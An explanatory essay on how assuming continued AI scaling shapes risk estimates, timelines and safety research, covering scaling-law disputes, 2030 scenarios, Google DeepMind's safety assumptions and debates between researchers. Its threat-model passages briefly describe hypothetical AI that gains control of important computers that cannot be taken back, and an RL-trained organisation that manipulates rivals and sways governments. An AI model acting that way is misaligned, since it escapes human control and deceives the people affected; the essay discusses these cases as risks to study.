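# How assuming continued scaling shapes AI risk arguments and research priorities

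## What scaling is and how it could end

Scaling means improving AI systems by increasing the computing power, data and model size used to build or run them. It accounts for much of the past decade's progress in AI, including the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and other data, then refine it with further training. Many arguments about the dangers of AI are based on the assumption that scaling will keep working, and so is much research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Conditioning on scaling means reasoning as if scaling will continue, whether or not one states the assumption.

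Threat models, research agendas, timelines and views about takeoff all rest on some picture of how AI improves, and the usual picture is scaling. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. For example, a company might train a system that ends up with goals nobody intended, give it control of important computers, and be unable to take that control back. A research agenda is a sustained programme of safety work built on shared assumptions and methods. A timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI able to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, or to take control from humans. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and guesses about its length range from weeks to decades.

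### Where the computing power goes

Researchers measure training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, in arithmetic steps. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For the models that use the most compute, the count has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 3,000. A leading run already costs around $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion.

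Until recently, most of this went into pretraining. The model receives a passage and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make its next prediction slightly better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the process, the model gains broad knowledge and skills. Researchers call the average size of its prediction mistakes its error, or loss.

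Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to good ones and weakens whatever led to bad ones. Answers can be judged by human preferences or, in maths and programming, by an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works. This stage used to take comparatively little computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, observe that over the past year the training that follows general pretraining has started to match and overtake it in computing power. However, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), judge that improvements from reasoning training carry over to other tasks less than improvements from pretraining do.

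A trained model also uses computing power each time it answers. Reasoning models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they give an answer. The extra computing substantially improves results on hard maths and science questions, so developers can now improve performance without training a larger model.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing power. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of two to six a year; the range is wide because the rate is hard to measure. Because a better algorithm acts like extra hardware, forecasters often multiply the gains from hardware, investment and algorithms into a single measure called "effective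 compute". Genewein and colleagues assume annual growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down to tenfold a year. Using 6 for algorithms, the top of Bengio and colleagues' range, would give more than twentyfold. The factors also may not be independent. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much algorithms would keep improving if computing power stopped growing.

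### The simplest scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. The simplest version uses computing power alone:

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

Here C is the amount of training compute and L(C) is the error of a model trained with that amount. E is the error that no amount of compute removes, since even a perfect predictor would sometimes get the next word wrong. The rest, kC^(−a), is the error that compute can remove. The constant k sets how large it is at the start, and the small positive exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers find E, k and a by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to their errors. They have also proposed more complex formulas, and they dispute the fits.

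This example uses E = 1.5, k = 1 and a = 0.1, with compute measured in units of one modest training run. These values make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real model.

| Compute (C) | Removable error | Total error (L) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.794 | 2.294 | 0.206 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 2.131 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 2.001 | 0.130 |
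| 10,000 | 0.398 | 1.898 | 0.103 |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Each absolute gain is therefore about a fifth smaller than the one before it and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the removable error takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is 2^10, or 1,024 times, when a = 0.1. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes a little over four years.

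Diminishing returns are part of the law, so a disappointing gain from the newest model does not by itself mean that the law has failed. It would have failed if the model's error were clearly above the curve. Bengio and colleagues note that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is an observed regularity that may break at scales nobody has tried. The formula also describes only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, which now take a growing share of the computing power, need their own curves.

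### Three things "scaling continues" can mean

Someone who expects scaling to continue may mean that inputs will keep growing, that error will keep falling as predicted, or that models will keep gaining useful abilities. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

Whether inputs keep growing depends mostly on money, chips, electricity and data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computing power could keep growing at its current rate until around 2030 without hitting hard limits on chips or energy, provided that investors keep paying. They consider continued investment a major source of uncertainty. Data is a tighter constraint in one respect, because the public internet holds only about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on close to that amount. Images, video and machine-generated data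 could fill the gap, but only if developers learn to extract as much from them as from text.

Whether error keeps falling as predicted is a technical question that does not depend on anyone's budget, so the curve might hold even at a scale that no company ever pays for.

Arguments about risk depend mostly on the claim about abilities, because low prediction error is not harmful in itself. Prediction error is only loosely linked to ability. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it anyway. Bengio and colleagues reasonably read this as a sign that more scaling may not bring proportionate economic value, but a model can be too expensive for what it adds even when no ability has stalled. Abilities can also improve faster than the error curve suggests. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step,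 where a forecaster watching the error curve would have expected slow improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that some apparent jumps may come from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct sum will show no progress while a model goes from getting half the digits right to getting nearly all of them right.

### Slowdown, plateau and paradigm shift

In a slowdown, AI keeps improving by the same methods but at a lower rate. For example, if investors became less willing to fund ever larger data centres, training compute might grow twofold a year instead of fivefold. The scaling law would still hold, but each tenfold step in the table above would take three years and four months instead of seventeen months. The claim about inputs would have failed, at least at the old pace, but the same abilities would still arrive later. Progress can also slow without any drop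 in spending, if error starts to fall more slowly than the scaling law predicts. Someone who saw only the finished products might struggle to tell which of the two had happened.

A plateau occurs when current methods stop improving the abilities that matter for the argument at hand. This can happen even while data centres grow and error keeps falling as predicted. Hobbs and colleagues describe such a case, "AI as a narrow tool", in which reinforcement learning keeps improving systems at coding and mathematics, but the skill does not spread to other areas. The systems still lose track of what they are doing on long tasks and cannot combine small tasks into a larger project. This is a plateau for a threat model in which AI pursues its own plans over many months, but not for one in which criminals use AI to find flaws in software. A claim that AI has "hit a wall" is therefore hard to assess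 without knowing which abilities the speaker means.

A paradigm shift occurs when the leading AI systems are built with a substantially different learning method. Researchers can then no longer rely on the claim about predicted error, because the curve they fitted to the old method may not describe the new one. Inputs may still keep growing, and abilities may arrive faster than before. Genewein and colleagues give as possible examples completely new architectures or training procedures, chips that imitate the spiking of biological neurons, and models that learn by reinforcement from the start. They classify longer working memory and continual learning (acquiring new skills after release) as "evolutions" of the current approach rather than paradigm shifts.

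The border between an evolution and a shift is blurry. Hobbs and colleagues call reinforcement learning for reasoning a notable departure from the earlier paradigm of predicting the next word, and it did change where developers spend their computing power. But reasoning models are still pretrained neural networks with further training, so they are an evolution by the definition above. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, with no pretraining on human text, would be a much better candidate for a shift.

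The three can also happen in sequence. Genewein and colleagues expect that a paradigm shift, if one comes, will probably be a response to a ceiling on the current approach, since a ceiling would make researchers search seriously for alternatives.

### The official scenarios for 2030

Governments' advisers have not settled on any one of these futures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios for 2030.

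| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What brings it about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Existing methods hit limits, investment drops, or no major new algorithms appear | Passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that handles longer computer tasks but cannot robustly learn new skills | Scaling yields less, investors hold back, and hardware, energy and data run short | Antibiotic discovery after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s |
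| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Larger training runs, stronger reasoning systems and new algorithms | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | Scaling, algorithmic breakthroughs and AI that speeds up AI research | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

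The stalled scenario corresponds to a plateau and the slow scenario to a slowdown. No row covers a paradigm shift. The closest is the parallel for acceleration, DNA sequencing, which improved so quickly because of new sequencing methods, but the acceleration scenario itself describes gains within existing approaches to AI. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) addresses a paradigm shift more directly. It allows that human-level general AI may come well after 2030 if developers first need a major change of paradigm, and it warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough later.

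Hobbs and colleagues give the full reasoning behind the four scenarios. They assign no probabilities to them and consider the evidence too thin to dismiss any. They say progress might stall because reasoning skills may not spread beyond fields like maths and coding, and because larger models already seemed to be bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. But they think at least some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, given the past record. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

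The four outcomes can all be plausible without being equally likely, and measured progress has already exceeded the stalled scenario. Their paper, which uses information up to October 2025, measures progress by the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. For the stall, they assumed that this length would double once more and then stop growing, which gave about four hours in mid-2030. For slower progress, with each doubling taking 30% longer than the one before, they got about two days. But the Government Office for Science reports that the evaluation group METR had already measured 12 hours by February 2026, three times the stalled scenario's figure for 2030. The length was about 4 minutes in March 2024, so it has doubled roughly every three months, compared with every seven months in the six-year trend given by Bengio and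 colleagues. The 12-hour figure overstates what AI can do unsupervised in an ordinary job, because the tasks are self-contained software and research problems and real work usually requires success more than half the time.

None of the newer British scenarios includes a full stall. In the two most pessimistic, progress slows only after 2028, and AI in 2030 is still substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. The evidence does not rule out a plateau, but one that began now would leave much stronger systems in place than the OECD's stalled scenario describes.

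## How the assumption enters an argument

Many arguments about AI risk start from a larger and more capable LLM and end with a probability of catastrophe. This is usually the probability given that scaling continues, written P(catastrophe | scaling continues). The overall probability, P(catastrophe), also covers futures in which scaling stops or a different kind of AI replaces LLMs.

The law of total probability connects the two. If we divide the future into cases that don't overlap and cover every possibility, the total risk is the sum of each case's probability multiplied by the risk within it. The example below uses invented numbers. "Scaling continues" here means that scaling goes far enough to produce transformative AI within some fixed period, such as 20 years.

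| Case | Probability | Risk in that case | Contribution to total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by scaling | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0600 | 61.5% |
| No transformative AI in the period | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | 7.7% |
| Transformative AI by a new paradigm | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0300 | 30.8% |
| Total | 1.00 | – | 0.0975 | 100% |

An analyst who considered only the scaling case would estimate the risk at 0.10, close to the total of 0.0975. But 38% of the total risk lies outside that case, most of it in a new paradigm that has only a 15% chance of arriving. A research field that considered only the scaling case when setting its priorities would have nobody working on that 38%.

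A short formula gives the error in the total, with S for the scaling case and C for catastrophe:

P(C | S) − P(C) = P(not S) × [P(C | S) − P(C | not S)]

In the example, the error is 0.40 × (0.10 − 0.09375), or 0.0025. It is small because the other futures are, on average, about as dangerous as the scaling one. If they were exactly as dangerous, the error would be zero, even though they would account for 40% of the risk. Conversely, if the new-paradigm risk were 0.02 instead of 0.20, the total would be 0.0705. The scaling figure would then overstate the total by about 42%, even though only 15% of the risk would lie outside the scaling case.

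Another slip is to multiply 0.60 by 0.10 and quote 0.06 as the total, which treats every future without scaling as perfectly safe.

### Conditioning openly

An argument can still legitimately assume continued scaling. Authors who are open about this state the assumption, give reasons for it and explain what would follow if it failed. If they leave it unstated, readers have to work out for themselves that the argument depends on it.

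Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early, explicit case for this assumption in 2016, before there were LLMs to study. He called AI "prosaic" if it could match human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In practice that meant using known learning methods with far more data and computing power. He claimed only that there was a chance above 10% that someone would build such an AI.

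The argument works even at such modest odds. If prosaic AI is plausible, researchers already have a rough description of a system that they don't know how to align with what people actually want. Christiano imagined an organisation trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might outcompete companies run by people, but it might also manipulate rivals or sway governments. Nobody had a method for making it serve its shareholders' wishes rather than maximise an easily calculated number. Waiting for more information would not help much, because prosaic AI by definition arrives without the new insight into intelligence that might have made alignment easier.

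Christiano also put a limit on how much less useful alignment work is when researchers don't know what future systems will look like. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on one unknown detail, and the most likely version of that detail has a probability of 1/4. An hour spent preparing for that version has a one-in-four chance of being useful. Knowing the detail in advance would make the hour certain to be useful, so the knowledge multiplies the hour's expected value by at most four. In general the factor is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely version. This is reassuring when p is large, but at p = 0.02 the factor is 50, and starting early looks much less attractive.

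Christiano had two further reasons. Prosaic AI is likelier if powerful AI comes soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He also expected later kinds of AI to reuse many of the same techniques, so some of the work would carry over. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, but that doing so would give developers a strong reason to coordinate on a different path.

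He concluded that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. That seems reasonable for 2016, but it does not settle how large the focus should be once most of the field works on it. His factor of ten relied on diminishing returns to effort over time, and returns also diminish as more people work on the same topic.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Google DeepMind's safety plan is a more detailed example of open conditioning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They state five assumptions about how developers will build it.

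| Assumption | Main reasons | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm continuation: leading AI keeps coming from scaled-up computing and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | A strong record, no clear barrier before 2030 and no close competitor | Research on supervising and monitoring systems that learn |
| No human ceiling: progress does not stop at human level | AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins | AI helps people to supervise AI |
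| Uncertain timelines: powerful AI might or might not arrive by 2030 | Forecasts disagree widely, and past ones did badly | "Anytime" measures that developers could quickly add to today's training methods |
| Potential for accelerating improvement: AI research by AI could speed itself up | Some economic models allow it, and the evidence on software research is inconclusive | AI takes on more of the safety work, so that it can keep pace |
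| Approximate continuity: no large jumps in general ability without large increases in inputs | Such jumps are rare in other technologies and in broad tests of AI | Test and correct the plan as AI improves, and leave much stronger systems for later |

Current paradigm continuation would be false if progress stalled before AI became able to cause severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the present one. Shah and colleagues argue against a stall because computing power, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years, and it would be surprising if they stopped bringing gains. They also doubt that a new paradigm will take over, because the current one has most of the money and trained people, and its success leaves little incentive to fund risky alternatives. They know of no rival that comes close. They concede that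 rising computing costs could push developers to look for something cheaper, and that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past.

How much the plan suffers if the assumption is wrong depends on how it is wrong. If progress stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but the plan would "fail relatively gracefully" because the dangers it addresses would shrink as well. After a paradigm shift, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate, and Shah and colleagues would have to rethink their approach. In the invented example, the plan loses little in the case with a risk of 0.03 but could lose a great deal in the case with a risk of 0.20.

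Google DeepMind also defines the "current paradigm" very broadly. The alternatives it mentions are computer emulations of human brains and AI that makes little use of learning. Its definition would even cover a system with no pretraining on human text, the previous section's example of a likely paradigm shift. This breadth makes the assumption more likely to be true but less useful as a justification. The assumption supports research on supervising trained systems in general, but gives weaker support to methods that need something more specific, such as an AI that writes out its reasoning in words people can follow.

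Approximate continuity is the assumption that AI abilities will not jump suddenly relative to inputs such as research effort. If AI began doing most AI research, abilities might rise sharply within months, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have risen sharply too. Continuity allows Google DeepMind to plan for the abilities that the next few rounds of scaling might bring and to correct mistakes along the way, instead of preparing for arbitrarily powerful AI all at once. Some surprises are tolerable, provided that they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

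The evidence for continuity is fairly good, at least for LLMs. Forecasts of average scores on broad tests, made for models with ten times the computing power, have been off by up to 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin but far from a sudden jump. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a single increase in computing power, of about ten times or more, took a model from guessing to more than 90% correct. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems. They also identify a gap in the argument. Someone outside the company that made a model might discover a better way of using it after its release, which would give the public abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

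Continuity also relies on the current paradigm lasting. Shah and colleagues accept that the historical record of rare jumps may not apply after a large enough paradigm shift. They consider it unlikely, but possible, that a radically different training technique could cause a jump even within the current paradigm. A paradigm shift that made the plan's methods unsuitable could therefore also remove its early warning.

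The plan carefully states that it assumes current paradigm continuation, but its extended summary leaves this out of its list of four background assumptions. The summary does mention a focus on models trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, but someone who read only the summary could easily miss how much depends on the assumption.

Individual researchers can say openly, in a sentence or two, that their work depends on an assumption. *My research agenda and work* (2026) is based on a bet that the first AI capable of taking over will be an LLM with added systems for continuous learning and for managing its own goals. The paper states that this is not certain and names a rival account that could overtake it.

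### Acting on an unstated assumption

That rival account comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects transformative AI to work more like the human brain than like an LLM. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) describes a "weird disconnect" among people who work on AI risk. When asked directly, some give a probability of 50% or more that transformative AI will be quite unlike today's LLMs, but in everything else they say and do, they seem certain that it will be an LLM or a close relative.

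Byrnes says this is an impression, not a survey, based on reading what colleagues write and talking to some of them, and that it does not apply to everyone. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he repeats the observation and estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He supports this with a list of organisations and one quick check of a research forum, where he scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that did not depend on LLMs. That check measures what people write about rather than what they believe, and someone who gives LLMs a 30% chance of becoming transformative could still have good reasons to write about nothing else.

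Other evidence is mixed, and although the disconnect exists, nobody knows how common it is. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the GPT-4 era, many safety researchers expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up LLM with some tweaks and additions, while a smaller number thought it would take larger breakthroughs. Researchers who expect LLMs to reach human level and work on LLMs show no disconnect. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, told Byrnes that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance it will basically be a scaled-up LLM. He also said that most of his own work assumes only that developers can train the AI and that takeoff is relatively slow. But one reader admitted that everyone had focused so heavily on descendants of LLMs that "I just stopped thinking about" the alternatives.

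The assumption of continued scaling can enter each part of an argument separately. A researcher might take a timeline from trends in training compute, a threat model from the behaviour of chatbots, and an estimate of how many companies could build dangerous AI from the price of data centres. The final risk estimate then looks unconditional, even though it leaves out the chance of a new paradigm, which its author may put at 50%.

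### Are the scaling cases more urgent and tractable?

Byrnes's charitable explanation for the disconnect is that people may concentrate on LLM scenarios because these are more urgent and tractable, while accepting that they may never happen. His uncharitable explanation is that people don't really believe the probabilities they give.

There is a reasonable defence of assuming continued scaling when choosing what to work on. If LLMs become transformative, they will probably do so soon, and researchers who wait will have missed the chance to help. Researchers can also run experiments on LLMs today, which they can't do on a system that hasn't been invented yet. An hour of work on the scaling case may therefore prevent more harm than an hour on a likelier or more dangerous case that nobody knows how to approach.

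How urgent it is to prepare for a new paradigm depends on when it would arrive and how much warning researchers would get. Byrnes guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away. He expects at most two years between when it seems irrelevant and when it far surpasses people, so researchers would have to start preparing while it still looks like a toy. Greenblatt disagrees, expecting weaker versions to come first, to need a great deal of computing power, and to work in combination with LLMs. If he is right, researchers can postpone much of the work on a new paradigm until they see one coming, whereas on Byrnes's view they would then have too little time to do it.

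Tractability is a good reason for one person or company to specialise, but a whole field can divide its effort among several topics. Shah and colleagues similarly consider their focus on current methods appropriate for a leading developer's main safety programme, but also recommend investing in slower research that could offer stronger guarantees, such as agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and formal methods. Even if LLMs come first, deciding whether they should get 60% or 95% of the effort requires a model of how returns fall as more people work on each topic.

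The defence also covers only the choice of what to work on. It does not justify quoting 0.10 as the overall risk or designing public policy as if LLMs were the only route. Byrnes gives the example of a pause on very large training runs. He thinks it would probably help if transformative AI will be an LLM but would probably backfire otherwise, because researchers who could not scale would put more effort into finding new algorithms. A policymaker who had heard only about the first possibility would not know about this trade-off.

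If LLMs stop scaling, forecasts may need less correction than research plans. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that new paradigms have often allowed scaling to continue after an old method ran out. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from the same point at a similar rate. An extrapolation of today's trends would then be roughly right even though its assumption about LLMs was false, but the resumed progress would not make safety methods designed for LLMs fit the new paradigm. Alexander's account also requires a suitable replacement to be available when companies need it, which is far from guaranteed.

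### The reverse error

Some people make the opposite mistake of arguing that LLMs will never become transformative AI and inferring that there is little to worry about. Byrnes accepts the premise but says he is annoyed by how often he sees the inference. One of his examples is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which concludes that a language model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent but that an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that people will then build AI with robot bodies, and that Rao stops where the discussion of risk should begin. Another example is Sarah Constantin's post "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agrees that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life is difficult or perhaps impossible. She disagrees only about whether AGI will come soon and from scaling LLMs.

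The premise requires only that LLMs plateau in the sense defined earlier, which still allows them to improve. In a 2026 update, Byrnes compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better but are not going to take over the world.

In the invented example, ruling out the scaling case may barely reduce the total risk. If the other two cases stay in proportion, the probability of "no transformative AI" rises to 62.5% and that of a new paradigm to 37.5%. The total risk is then 0.625 × 0.03 + 0.375 × 0.20, or about 0.094, slightly lower than before. If all of the scaling case's probability went to "no transformative AI" instead, the total would fall to 0.0555, a real improvement but still more than half of the original risk. The size of the reduction therefore depends on how likely a new paradigm is to arrive within the period.

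There is a fair argument that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon if LLMs fizzle. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that the success of LLMs is the main reason anyone expects it soon. Neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's core algorithm without finding it, so the commenter thought the failure of LLMs would justify "a big sigh of relief". A reply gave a reason for concern that does not rely on LLMs. Researchers can now afford training runs that use roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Such a run costs about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, so far more people will be able to experiment at that scale. The same commenter put the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if current progress fizzles.

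Alexander reaches a higher figure with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough is a years old, the usual form of the law puts the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one at a/(a + t). The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of an equally big advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

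The method is crude. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given an even chance of a comparable breakthrough by 2019, but the next landmark on Alexander's list is from 2022. It also assumes that one more breakthrough would be enough. Still, his estimate, the commenter's 20% and Byrnes's 5 to 25 years all put a meaningful chance of transformative AI within an ordinary career, a period over which governments plan for infrastructure and climate change.

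When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The accompanying expert panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, so its discussions came before METR measured AI completing 12-hour software tasks. Even if the 76% are right, the survey question covered only one method, so the result doesn't show whether AGI built by another method would be safe.

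In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, drew a related inference when he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In his statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that those narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He said the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different specialities. Sacks did not claim that progress had stopped, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the situation could change.

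His evidence counts against the idea that one company would pull far ahead at the level of ability AI had reached by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do AI research on its own, and it is irrelevant to threat models that don't require a single leader, such as criminals misusing a widely available model. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned at the time that policymakers would pick up the story of an AI slowdown and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent, even though measured progress was still fast.

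## Disputes over scaling laws and whether progress will continue

The usual evidence that progress will continue is a curve fitted to past results, and researchers have misread such curves before. The most serious misreading concerned how developers should divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text, which they have to decide before the run begins.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the size of models

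Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable settings). Error fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trends bending, though they noted that error must flatten out before it reaches zero. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

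In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, was trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tests.

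Their formula splits the removable error into two parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from too little training. Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on less text. The best model size then grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If the two kinds of error shrink at the same rate, a is 0.5 and developers should scale size and data equally. Kaplan and colleagues had put a at 0.73. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would be about 155 times as large if a is 0.73 and about 32 times as large if a is 0.5.

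*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected the method step by step, using more than 900 training runs.

| Setup | Exponent a | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.864 | 0.998 |
| Also counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.699 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.994 |
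| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.999 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.998 |

The warm-up is an opening phase in which training makes only small adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up for every model, and small models needed extra text to get through it. The last layer also accounts for a much larger share of the computation in small models than in large ones. Because these errors mostly affected the small models, they tilted the line instead of moving all of it up or down, so its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated.

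Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the gap between their scaling law and Kaplan's on the learning-rate schedule, which turned out to matter little. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of it to the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which Kaplan and colleagues didn't count. Starting from Hoffmann's law, they simulated small models without counting those parameters and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. Counted that way, the true relationship looks like a power law over a limited range but isn't one.

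Every fit in the table has an R² above 0.99, including the one that would have led a developer to build a model several times too large. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a curve will hold outside the data it was fitted to.

### Re-fitting Hoffmann's data

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways, and the third contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published figure. The original third fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20. It also put the exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead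 of summing them.

The corrected exponent is about 0.51, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, and its uncertainty is roughly 50 times wider than the original paper reported. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) found a similarly wide interval from its own extraction of the published data. The re-fit therefore supported Hoffmann's practical advice but showed that the published formula, which other researchers had been using in theories of why scaling works, was wrong.

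Some uncertainty remains even with better fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard procedure on four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched each set at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same error. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals 20 months to three years of growth. Some of the spread arose because the standard procedure often missed the best fit. But on an artificial data set, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

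The recommended ratio of text to parameters also depends on the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas, and at the scale of the largest training runs, its ratio differs from Hoffmann's by a factor of 100.

People can also miss a scaling law that exists. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied the number of training settings they tried for each small model. They found no law with 4 settings, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. A disappointing result from a small experiment may therefore mean only that nobody tuned the model properly.

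In all of these fits, error falls as compute grows. The disputes are about how fast it falls and how best to allocate compute. The fits are good support for the claim that error will keep falling over roughly another tenfold increase in compute, but much weaker support for any particular error value predicted several orders of magnitude out.

### From error to abilities

A model's abilities, as measured by test scores, are much harder to forecast than its error. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) examined why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Part of the difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and its nearest rival 35%, so it answers correctly. A larger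 model might raise the right answer to 45% but the rival to 50%, and so get the question wrong despite giving the right answer a higher probability than before.

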